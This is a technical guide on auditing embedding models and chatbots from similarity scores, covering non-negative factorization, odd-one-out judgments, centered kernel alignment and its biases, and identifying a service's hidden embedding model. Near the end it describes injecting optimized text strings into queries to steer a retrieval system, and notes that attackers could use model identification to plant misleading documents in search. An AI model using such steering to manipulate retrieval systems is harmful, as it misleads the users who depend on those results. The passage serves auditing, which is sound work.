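A probe can test only for properties that the auditor has thought of and labelled. If a recruitment service's embeddings group CVs by the software that produced each file, a probe will miss this unless someone has labelled the CVs by software. An auditor can instead break the similarity matrix into dimensions, look at the items that rank highest on each one, and only then try to name what they share.

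### Why eigenvectors are hard to name

The eigenvectors of a similarity matrix already provide a set of axes, but these seldom match properties that people have words for. Suppose a model has one dimension for animals and another for food. It places "dog" at (1, 0), "bread" at (0, 1), and "chicken", which is both, at (0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0 for dog and bread, 0.6 for dog and chicken, and 0.8 for bread and chicken. From these scores, classical scaling produces other coordinates that fit equally well:

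| | Animal | Food | First eigenvector axis | Second eigenvector axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| bread | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| chicken | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The first axis points straight at "chicken" because that direction accounts for as much of the total as possible. The second contrasts "dog" with "bread". Adding other items to the test set could move both axes.

Requiring every coordinate to be zero or positive solves the problem here. Dog and bread lie on the two edges of the region where both coordinates are non-negative, so any rotation would push one of them outside it. That leaves only the animal and food axes, in either order. Under this constraint, dimensions can add to the similarity of two items but never cancel each other out, which makes them easier to read as shared properties. Symmetric non-negative matrix factorization uses this constraint and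 writes the similarity matrix as S = WW′, where W is a table of the coordinates, called loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension.

### When the dimensions are unique

By the rotation theorem, two exact factorizations of the similarity matrix with as many dimensions as its rank can differ only by an orthogonal matrix Q. If loadings must be nonnegative, the dimensions are therefore unique, apart from their order, when every Q that does more than reorder them makes some loading negative.

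Non-negative loadings are unique up to the order of the dimensions if each dimension has a pure item, which loads on that dimension and no other. If multiplying the loadings by an orthogonal matrix Q gives another non-negative solution, the pure item for dimension k becomes a positive multiple of the kth row of Q, so Q has no negative entries. The columns of Q are at right angles, and two non-negative columns at right angles can't both have a non-zero entry in the same row. Each row of Q therefore contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so Q only reorders the dimensions. *On Mixed Memberships and Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) relies on pure members in the same way for networks whose members can belong to several communities. *Orthogonal symmetric non-negative matrix factorization under the stochastic block model* (2016) proves uniqueness for the simpler case where every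 item loads on exactly one dimension.

Pure items for different dimensions must score exactly 0 against each other. A model with 40 dimensions would need 40 test items that all score 0 with one another, which would be hard to find in real data. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) explains it geometrically. The cone spanned by the items' loadings must contain the round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region.

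The condition can fail even when every item and every dimension has a zero loading. Suppose six items have the loadings (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1). Subtracting each loading from 2 gives a second solution. The first two items become (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2), and their inner product is still 4. The subtraction is equivalent to a rotation, so all the other inner products are unchanged too. But a dimension that the auditor would have called "animal" is now strongest for the items that are least like animals. If the loadings were 3, 1 and 0 instead, the same rotation would make some of them negative, and the condition would hold. In this pattern, the dimensions are unique only if the larger loading is more than twice the smaller nonzero one.

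*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that sparse tables of loadings typically meet the condition and that dense ones often don't. An auditor can therefore be more confident in dimensions that each involve only a few items.

A non-negative factorization can also need more dimensions than the rank. Suppose neighbouring seasons have a cosine of 0.5 and opposite seasons 0. The eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so three dimensions are enough if loadings can be negative. If they can't, opposite seasons can't load on the same dimension, because their cosine would then be above 0. Each of the four pairs of neighbouring seasons therefore needs its own dimension. An auditor who factorized the scores for the twelve months this way would likewise find overlapping stretches of the calendar instead of a circle.

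### Fitting loadings to noisy and missing scores

Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), which Florian Mahner, Ka Chun Lam and colleagues present in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, applies this idea to real score matrices. It looks for the non-negative W that minimizes

½ Σ (S_ij − (WW′)_ij)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs with a known score. Missing pairs don't affect the fit, but WW′ still predicts a score for each of them.

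Products of non-negative loadings can't be negative, so the scores must not be negative. This rules out centering, which always creates some negative entries. For embeddings with entries of both signs, Mahner, Lam and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel with σ equal to 0.4 times the median distance between items. An auditor with cosines can do the same, because cosines determine the distances between unit vectors. With this σ, two items at the median distance get a kernel score of 0.04, and two items at half that distance get 0.46, so the factorization mainly describes which items are close neighbours. A Gaussian kernel matrix has full rank, so the number of dimensions SRF finds depends on σ and is not the number the embeddings span.

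The fitting procedure uses a working copy Z of the similarity matrix and a table of corrections:

1. Start with random loadings.
2. Adjust the loadings one at a time so that WW′ moves towards Z plus a third of the corrections. A formula gives each adjustment.
3. Update Z. For a pair with a known score, the new value is a weighted average of the score and the current prediction, less a quarter of the correction. For a missing pair, it is the prediction itself, since its correction stays at zero.
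4. Add three times the difference between Z and WW′ to the corrections, and repeat until the two matrices agree.

Suppose a pair has a score of 0.8, the current prediction is 0.6 and there is no correction yet. The weights are 1 for the score and 3 for the prediction, so Z becomes (0.8 + 1.8)/4 = 0.65. The correction becomes 3 × (0.65 − 0.6) = 0.15, and the next target for the loadings is 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, so the researchers run the procedure 30 times and keep the run most similar to the others. They don't average the runs because the average of several good solutions may not be a good solution.

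SRF assumes that scores are missing at random. A service that hides every score below 80 breaks this assumption, and a fit to the remaining scores will tend to predict values that are too high for the hidden pairs.

### Why random hold-outs inflate the number of dimensions

The usual way to choose the number of dimensions is to hide some entries, fit W to the rest, and see which number predicts the hidden entries best. This doesn't work well for similarity matrices because a small share of the scores can determine the rest, which is also why anchor items save queries. Suppose 100 items use exactly five dimensions. The Nyström formula can compute all 4,950 scores from the 485 scores of five suitable anchors with each other and with the other 95 items. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 3,960 scores, so the training scores already determine the hidden ones.

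Without noise, a fit with five dimensions predicts the held-out scores perfectly, but so does a fit with six or seven, because either can reproduce the five-dimensional solution. The error curve therefore flattens after five dimensions instead of showing a clear minimum there. Noise adds a small penalty for extra dimensions, but with so many training scores per loading, the penalty is easy to miss, and the auditor may pick too many dimensions.

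Mahner, Lam and colleagues prove that the hidden entries can also be determined when the known scores don't follow the anchor pattern, provided there are enough of them. Their remedy is to restrict how much of the matrix each fit sees:

1. Count the leading eigenvectors that stay stable when random scores are removed.
2. Find the smallest fraction of scores, p, that preserves at least 90% of the total carried by those eigenvectors.
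3. Keep a random 1.25p of the pairs, up to 95%, and discard the rest.
4. Run five-fold cross-validation on the pairs that remain, so that each fit trains on a fraction p of all pairs.
5. Repeat this five times for each candidate number of dimensions, choose the number with the lowest average error, and refit on the full matrix.

The restriction can be mild. In the team's analysis of a CLIP model, described below, p was 0.71, so each fit used about 1.2 million scores to estimate roughly 74,000 loadings. The theoretical number of scores needed to determine a matrix includes logarithmic factors, so it is hard to say whether the hidden scores were independent tests. Simulations are better evidence for the method than this argument.

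### How well the method works

In simulations with known dimensions, SRF estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two common methods, parallel analysis and the scree test, which looks for the point where the eigenvalues level off. SRF also predicted missing scores better than filling the gaps with medians or nearest neighbours at nearly every level of missing data. It recovered the dimensions accurately when each item loaded on few of them, but less accurately as they became more diffuse and overlapped more. The uniqueness conditions may explain this decline, since diffuse loadings leave more room for rotation.

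The researchers then applied the method to similarity data from people, brains and a model.

| Data | Items | Dimensions | R² | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements of images by similarity | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | Above 0.99 |
| People's ratings of animal images | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | Above 0.99 |
| People's ratings of varied images | 120 | 6 | 0.86 | Above 0.99 |
| People's odd-one-out choices for objects | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
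| CLIP ViT-L/14, image embeddings | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Recordings from a macaque visual area | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Brain scans of one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| People's word associations | 8,647 | 268 | Not applicable | 0.94 |

Across the seven dense datasets, the dimensions reproduce a median of 88% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.88). For the word associations, which link only 1.27% of word pairs, the loadings ranked a true association above an unassociated pair 95% of the time. Reliability measures how closely the dimensions from different random starts agree. Even when reliability is high, other solutions could fit the scores equally well.

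The CLIP result is the closest to an audit. From the similarities of 1,854 object images, the method recovered dimensions for perceptual properties such as colour and semantic ones such as whether something is alive. The researchers had the embeddings, but the Gaussian kernel depends only on distances. An auditor with accurate image-to-image cosines could therefore compute the distances between the unit-length embeddings and run the same analysis on those.

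Dimensions can also help test a named property. Representational similarity analysis compares the property with the whole matrix, where the other properties dilute it. SRF first separates the dimensions and then tests the property against the best-matching one. In simulations with four independent properties, SRF detected the true properties at much higher noise levels. Its advantage was even larger when the simulated dimensions came from human similarity judgments, especially for properties that accounted for little of the variation. In these tests, however, SRF was given the correct number of dimensions, which an auditor would have to estimate.

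A stable dimension may still have no recognizable meaning. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, factorized the similarity matrices of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions. People labelled 78% of the dimensions that seldom recurred in other models as neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Yet how often a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's scores. An auditor who reports only the dimensions with obvious names may therefore leave out much of what drives the similarities. An auditor may also report dimensions that aren't real, because with too many dimensions SRF can fit noise that happens to look meaningful.

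### Asking a chat model about similarity

A chat model usually returns no similarity scores, but an auditor can ask it to judge similarity. The simplest way is to ask for a rating, such as "From 1 to 9, how similar are these two things?" In an odd-one-out question, the auditor names three items and asks which fits least with the other two. Each answer yields two comparisons, because the remaining pair is judged more similar than either pair that includes the odd one out.

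The third item provides context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which collected such choices from people, gives the example of tomato and milk. They go together when the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

To fit an embedding to the answers, the same work gives every object a list of non-negative loadings and treats the inner product of two lists as their similarity. The probability that objects i and j form the most similar pair in a triplet with k is

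exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)].

If the three inner products are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The similarity of tomato and milk is the same whatever the third item is, but they are less likely to be the chosen pair when the third item is wine and milk is more similar to wine than to tomato. The fitting procedure searches for loadings that make the observed choices most probable, with a penalty on large loadings that pushes most of them to zero.

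An auditor can also convert the triplet answers to similarity scores and apply SRF. If two objects appear together in m triplets and are chosen as the most similar pair in c of them, their estimated similarity is (c + 1)/(m + 2), so 6 out of 8 becomes 0.7. On 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, SRF predicted 64.0% of held-out choices with 35 dimensions. The published embedding, fitted directly to the choices, predicted 64.1% with 66 dimensions.

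### A large study of object judgments

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put about 4.7 million odd-one-out questions on 1,854 objects to each of two models. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs. Both models are now old. The questions covered only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each pair of objects appeared about eight times.

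The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in the human data. People could easily name 60 of the dimensions for GPT-3.5, 57 for Gemini and 62 for humans. All three had dimensions for food, animals and vehicles. Only the human data had dimensions for colours such as red and black, while the models split some broad human categories into finer ones, such as fruits and vegetables. All three shared 38 of the 66 dimensions by a loose criterion, a correlation above 0.2.

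The embeddings predicted 56.7% of held-out choices for GPT-3.5 and 63.4% for Gemini, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Answers to repeated questions varied, so the best achievable figures were 65.1% and 73.8%. Du and colleagues report that their embeddings reached 87.1% and 85.9% of these ceilings, but guessing would already reach 51% and 45%. Each embedding covered about 74% of the gap between guessing and its ceiling. The rest may include patterns that 66 fixed dimensions can't express.

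### How the question changes the answer

An auditor of a score-based service knows that every score comes from the same embeddings. A chat model might produce a different similarity matrix if asked a different question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools, measuring similarity in three ways: from lists of each thing's features, from comparisons of which of two words is closer to a third, and from ratings on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in distances one method's results shared with another's.

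| Methods compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human results agreed well even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other judgments from Americans. GPT-3's feature lists shared 66% of their variation with its own hidden word vectors. Asking models to reason step by step made some of them more consistent, but none approached human consistency.

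The study used 30 concepts, and its models are now several generations old. The human ratings were averages over ten people, which removes noise that a single model's answers may retain, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from unstable concepts and how much from unreliable ratings.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, found much more stability in a newer model. They asked GPT-4o to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks. Their first prompt produced mostly low ratings, so they wrote another that encouraged ratings in the middle of the scale. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.923 and gave nearly identical maps. But they changed only the wording of a rating question, while Suresh and colleagues changed the task itself.

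The rock study also shows that using too few dimensions can hide a property. When the researchers rotated and stretched an eight-dimensional map of GPT-4o's ratings to match human ones, the axis for red and green hue correlated at only 0.32 with the human axis. With ten dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.80. An auditor who stopped at eight might have concluded that GPT-4o's judgments barely reflect hue. Because the rotation used human data as a target, it tested for known properties and did not discover new ones.

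Some items can be similar in more than one way. For example, 199 and 200 are close as quantities but share no digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) collects models' judgments about numbers in different contexts and separates them into similarity as strings of digits and similarity as quantities. An auditor who asks only one question can't tell which kind of similarity a model would use for another task.

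### Representation or behaviour

Judgments like these describe how a model answers questions about similarity. It is less clear that they describe its hidden vectors, because any system with consistent enough answers will produce an embedding. A lookup table filled with people's odd-one-out choices would yield neat dimensions for food and animals without storing those dimensions. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, six dimensions were enough to account for all of GPT-4o's choices about 32 materials. This shows that the choices were very orderly, but not that GPT-4o represents materials in six dimensions.

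Du and colleagues compared judgments directly with hidden vectors in two open models. For each model, they built one similarity matrix for 48 objects from its choices and another from the cosines of its hidden vectors. The matrices correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, so they shared about 30% and 14% of their variation. Most of the variation in the cosines is therefore missing from the judgments, and an auditor should be more cautious than the researchers, who present the result as support for using judgments to study closed models.

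The judgments can be right despite the low agreement, because a language model has no single vector for "dog", and the cosines depend on the layer and the surrounding text. The choices also matched human similarities better than the cosines did, clearly for Qwen2-VL (0.70 against 0.42) and barely for Llama (0.51 against 0.49). At least two explanations fit these correlations. The hidden vectors may carry much information that is irrelevant to the question, with the later layers picking out what matters, or the models may have learned from text how people compare things.

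Similarity judgments may not behave like distances. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgments violate the rules that distances obey. For example, people may find a small country more similar to a large one than the other way round. An auditor can check for such violations by asking about each pair in both orders and looking for large negative eigenvalues in the resulting matrix.

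Gemini sometimes declined to answer because it classified images as sensitive, and the missing answers are unlikely to be random. In an audit of how a model groups people, the missing comparisons could be the ones that matter most.

The kind of evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. If a company says that its chatbot treats two groups of applicants alike, the chatbot's judgments are direct evidence. If it says that the underlying model doesn't encode group membership, similar answers are weak evidence, because a model can encode a property without revealing it in its answers. In either case, the auditor should repeat the study with a different kind of question, check which dimensions reappear, and report both the dimensions and the exact questions.

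## Comparing two models or two versions of one model

An auditor who has found dimensions in one model may want to know whether a rival model has them too, or whether they remain after the provider's next update. The auditor can compare the two models' similarity matrices for the same test items without aligning the embeddings, because the matrices have the same size and rotating either model's embeddings leaves its matrix unchanged. Comparing the embeddings entry by entry would not answer the question, even with full access, because two models can have different widths and arbitrary orientations.

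### Centered kernel alignment

The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If K and L are the two models' similarity matrices, and K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH are the centered versions, then

CKA = Σ K̄_ij L̄_ij / √(Σ K̄_ij² × Σ L̄_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each item with itself. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation, shift and overall size. It is 0 when they have nothing in common.

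Suppose the test items are four documents: English law, English medical, French law and French medical. Model A encodes only language, so its embeddings are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Model B encodes language and topic equally, so its embeddings are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all divided by √2. The first row of A's similarity matrix is 1, 1, −1, −1 and the first row of B's is 1, 0, 0, −1. The products of their matching entries add up to 2, as they do for each of the other rows, so the total is 8. The squared entries add up to 16 for A and 8 for B, so CKA is 8/√(16 × 8) = 0.71. A third model that encodes only topic would also have a CKA of 0.71 with B, but 0 with A.

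Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change CKA, so an auditor can compare a service that returns cosines with one that returns (1 + cosine)/2. A nonlinear rescaling, such as squaring, generally lowers CKA even when the two models are identical.

### Why raw values mislead

Two unrelated models can have a high CKA if there are few test items. Suppose each model uses 100 dimensions equally and the auditor submits 200 items. The numerator's terms for different items roughly cancel, because they are positive about as often as negative. The terms that remain come from each item's score with itself, which is about 1 in both models, so they add up to about 200. The squared entries of each matrix add up to about 598, as in the earlier calculation of effective dimension, so CKA is about 200/598 = 0.33. If the models used 1,000 dimensions each,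 CKA would be about 0.83. With 100 dimensions and 2,000 items, it would be only about 0.05.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* shows the same effect in random data.

In that 2024 paper, the uncorrected CKA between random matrices with 1,024 rows depended heavily on the number of columns, which ranged from 10 to 250,000. A corrected version showed no similarity at any of these widths.

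The standard correction, which Song and colleagues published in 2012, leaves out every term that pairs an item with itself. It is equivalent to averaging over sets of four different items, as the corrected effective dimension does. With s for the first model's scores and t for the second's, the numerator is the average of

(s_ik − s_il − s_jk + s_jl)(t_ik − t_il − t_jk + t_jl)/4.

One sum in the denominator becomes the same average with s in both brackets, and the other becomes that average with t in both brackets. The correction needs only scores, so an auditor can always apply it.

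A few strong directions can also dominate CKA. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write it in terms of eigenvalues:

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_a M_ia / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ μ_a²).

Here the λ's and μ's are the eigenvalues of the two centered matrices, and M_ia is the squared cosine between the first model's eigenvector i and the second's eigenvector a. Suppose each matrix has one eigenvalue of 10 and twenty of 1. If the two top eigenvectors coincide and the first model's other eigenvectors are all orthogonal to the second's, CKA is 100/120 = 0.83, even though the models share only one direction out of 21 and that direction accounts for only a third of the sum of the eigenvalues.

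With text, the shared direction might be the language of each document. The auditor can check this by repeating the comparison on English documents alone. The auditor can also average the overlaps M between one model's ten leading eigenvectors and the other's without weighting them by eigenvalue, which gives 0.1 in this example.

Observing only some coordinates of each embedding, as neuroscientists do, has the opposite effect and lowers CKA. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the item-corrected CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

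1/√((1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)),

where γ is each representation's effective dimension and Q is the number of coordinates observed. If two identical representations have an effective dimension of 100, and a researcher sees a different random 50 coordinates of each, CKA comes out at about 0.34 instead of 1.

Their 2025 correction also leaves out terms that pair a coordinate with itself. In a synthetic test with a true CKA of 1, the corrected estimate stayed close to 1 even with few coordinates. As with the effective dimension, an auditor can't apply this correction from scores alone but normally doesn't need it.

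The problem would return if a service compressed its embeddings by random projection before comparing them. Working from similarity matrices, Kang and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of the full representation follow a power law, estimate how fast they fall, and use that rate to correct the overlaps between eigenvectors. The auditor would have to know how many coordinates remain after compression, and the method can recover only the leading eigenvectors.

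### Finding the chance level by shuffling

Instead of correcting each bias with its own formula, an auditor can measure what the score would be for unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this with the same kind of shuffling that tests a model against a hypothesis, and then rescale the result:

1. Compute the similarity measure, s, for the two matrices.
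2. Shuffle the items of one matrix as in that test and recompute the measure. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 values and take the 191st as the threshold τ, for a 5% significance level.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If CKA is 0.50 and τ is 0.35, the calibrated value is 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. Two identical representations still score 1. In simulations with unrelated random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 dimensions.

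Shuffling treats the items as interchangeable, which they aren't if the test set contains several versions of each CV. In that case, the auditor should shuffle whole CVs and keep the versions of each one together.

The method also corrects for the bias of picking the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest value. The highest of a thousand chance values is well above a typical one, so deeper models look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. An auditor would have the same problem when comparing a hidden service with every layer of an open model. The method applies the same random order to all the layers, records the highest value, and repeats this to get a threshold for the maximum.

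### Neighbourhood agreement and global agreement

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence included CKA and neighbour overlap. To compute neighbour overlap, a researcher lists each item's k nearest neighbours in both models, finds the share that appears on both lists, and averages it across items. For unrelated models the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. This chance level doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, whereas CKA's does.

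Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, on 1,024 images and their captions. The correlation between a pair's CKA and the capability of its language model was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends on the distances between close items showed no alignment after calibration. The researchers conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

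Two models can give every item the same nearest neighbour even when their global arrangements are unrelated. Suppose eight items form four tight pairs. Model A places the pairs at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line, and model B places the same pairs at −1, 3, −3 and 1. Every item's nearest neighbour is its partner in both models, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1. CKA is almost 0, because the two lists of positions have an inner product of 3 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 0. A test set with near-duplicates could make unrelated models appear to agree in the same way.

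Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the evidence against global convergence. The chance level of a maximum over layers rises with effective dimension, so calibration may lower the scores of larger models more. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

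They also show that neighbour overlap depends on the size of the test set. Adding items while keeping k fixed brings each item's kth neighbour closer, so overlap reflects finer details and tends to fall. In their experiments, overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of items, so an auditor who looks at 10 neighbours among 1,000 items should look at 100 among 10,000.

Neighbour overlap needs only ranked lists, so an auditor can use it when a service returns no scores. High overlap doesn't show that two services behave alike at a fixed threshold, such as a face-matching cut-off of 95, because behaviour at a threshold depends on the distances.

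### Finding the items that two models group differently

CKA gives one number and doesn't show where two models differ. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia, 2025) presents a method for finding these differences, Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC). SPEC subtracts the second model's similarity matrix from the first's, divides by the number of items and computes the eigenvectors of the result. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues point to items that only the first model groups together, and those with large negative eigenvalues point to items that only the second does.

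Suppose 100 documents are split equally among English law, English medicine, French law and French medicine. The first model gives two documents a similarity of 0.5 if they share a language and 0.2 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 if they share a topic and 0.2 otherwise. Subtracting the second model's similarity matrix from the first's leaves 0.3 for pairs that share only a language, −0.3 for pairs that share only a topic, and 0 for the rest. The resulting matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, 15 and −15, which become 0.15 and −0.15 after division by the number of documents. The eigenvector for 0.15 separates English from French, and the one for −0.15 separates law from medicine.

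Unlike CKA, SPEC requires both services to use the same scale. If one returned (1 + cosine)/2 instead of the cosine, the leading eigenvector would mostly reflect the added constant. Jalali and colleagues used Gaussian kernels and chose the widths so that the top eigenvalues of the two matrices differed by less than 0.01. An auditor who has cosines can compute Gaussian kernels from them and choose the widths in the same way.

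A theorem supports reading the eigenvectors as groups, but its bound is loose. Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 items. The first gives the other 100 identical embeddings at right angles to the 900, and the second puts those 100 at right angles to each other and to the 900. The leading eigenvector then has no weight outside the group of 100, but the theorem guarantees only that at most 41% of its squared weight is there. If the second model instead gives the 100 items cosines of 0.2 with each other, the theorem guarantees nothing.

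The experiments are more persuasive. In one, the researchers took photographs from ten ImageNet classes, printed unrelated words across them, and compared CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Images in the leading groups found only in CLIP shared a printed word, while images in the groups found only in DINOv2 shared visual content. In another, the researchers had GPT-4o write 10,000 sentences about professions, objects, genders and emotions. CLIP's text encoder grouped the sentences by object, while the language model RoBERTa grouped them by profession and gender.

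The researchers named these groups by looking at the top items, so the names are partly a matter of judgment. As a check, they took two groups of animal photographs found in DINOv2 but not in CLIP, and averaged the embeddings of each group's top four images. In DINOv2, four other images from the group were more similar to that average than four random images were, but in CLIP some of the random images scored higher.

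The same subtraction can reveal a small update to one model. Suppose 100 documents are in four languages, with scores of 0.5 within a language and 0.2 between languages, and an update raises the scores among the 25 Greek documents to 0.55. CKA between the two versions stays above 0.99, but the difference matrix, before division by 100, has an eigenvalue of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If each score has a random error of 0.01, noise alone would produce eigenvalues of at most about 0.28. The eigenvector for 1.2 would have nearly all its weight on the Greek documents.

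Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023), in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*, test each document separately for a difference between two models, using only lists of nearest neighbours. For each model, they build a "data kernel", a table with a 1 wherever one document is among another's k nearest neighbours. They fit a statistical model that gives each document a position in each table, align the two sets of positions, and measure how far each document moves. They simulate tables to estimate how much movement to expect by chance.

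One experiment compared two small language models trained on encyclopedia articles in 14 classes, with the articles about plants left out for one model. On 10,000 test articles with 64 neighbours each, the evidence of change was strongest for plants, followed by animals and natural places, because a model trained without plant articles also learns to represent related subjects differently. An auditor could use the test after an update to find affected topics without guessing them in advance.

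### Identifying a hidden embedding model

An auditor with a list of candidate models can run each one on the same items and compare its similarity scores with the service's. If the service returns cosines rounded to two decimals, the right model should match every score to within 0.005. One larger difference rules a candidate out, provided the service passes the text to the model unchanged. If the matching model is open or its maker sells embeddings, the auditor can get the vectors and no longer has to work from scores.

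An auditor can often identify a service's embedding model from its search results alone. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) assumes that the service searches a public collection and returns a few documents in no particular order. The attack runs each candidate model on the same collection and computes the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both results divided by the number in either. If the service returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 2, 3 and 4, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Any value below 1 eliminates the candidate.

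The best queries eliminate every wrong candidate at once. Ordinary questions are inefficient because good search models often agree on the answer. The researchers therefore tried random strings of letters, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself, which reach parts of the embedding space that have little to do with the documents. Some of the queries still distinguished the models when the service added a reranker.

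The method assumes that the true model is among the candidates. It would also eliminate the right model if the service split documents differently or used an approximate search that sometimes misses a close match.

Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, don't assume that the auditor knows the model. They tested their method on 53 search models with only 19 of them as candidates, so the correct answer was often "none of these". The method also doesn't need the whole document collection. They send queries to the service, pool the passages it returns, and check which candidate retrieves the same passages from the pool for each query. Queries about a single topic can work better than varied ones, because many passages are then plausible answers and the models can differ more in which ones they retrieve.

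If the service shows only an answer written by a language model, the researchers optimize a string of text for one candidate model and add it to each query. The string makes that candidate retrieve passages on a chosen topic but seldom has the same effect on other models. If the answer indicates that the retrieved passages are about that topic, the service probably uses that candidate.

| What the service shows | Correct identification |
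|---|---|
| Full ranking of passages | 100% |
| Top three passages, unordered | 94.3% |
| Only a written answer | 92.5% |

The method also worked on OpenWebUI, a popular system for answering questions from documents. An auditor could use it to check that a provider runs the model it promised. Attackers could use it too, because many ways of planting misleading documents in a search system depend on knowing the system's embedding model.

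These results are consistent with the evidence that models share neighbourhoods, because an overlap can be far above chance and still leave many differences in the top few results. Raelijohn and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which even models with similar representations often retrieved quite different sets of ten passages.

### Comparing language models by their answers

A chatbot returns text instead of scores or documents. If the auditor has an authentic copy of the promised model, they can compare its text outputs with the chatbot's, using a rank-based test like the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Without a copy, the auditor can compare the chatbot with other models whose properties are known.

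Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, build on the data kernel to do this:

1. Send the same questions to every model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an outside embedding model.
3. Average the vectors if a model answered the same question several times.
4. Measure the distance between two models by the differences between their vectors across all the questions.
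5. Apply classical scaling to the table of distances, which gives each model a position.
6. Train a classifier on the positions of the models with known properties, and apply it to the unknown one.

Like similarity judgments, the positions describe the models' answers, not their hidden vectors. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 2. The training data for half of them included questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. When the researchers compared the models' answers to ten questions on that subject, the two kinds of model formed separate groups. With ten questions on subjects that none of the models had trained on, the groups weren't easy to separate.

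Random variation in the answers adds noise to the positions. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that the estimated positions approach the true ones if the number of repeated answers per question grows faster than the cube of the number of models. For 100 models, the cube is a million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment with 50 models worked with a single answer to each question.

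### How many questions are enough

The choice of questions matters more than repetition. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, write the squared distance between two models' answers to a question q as

Σ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ.

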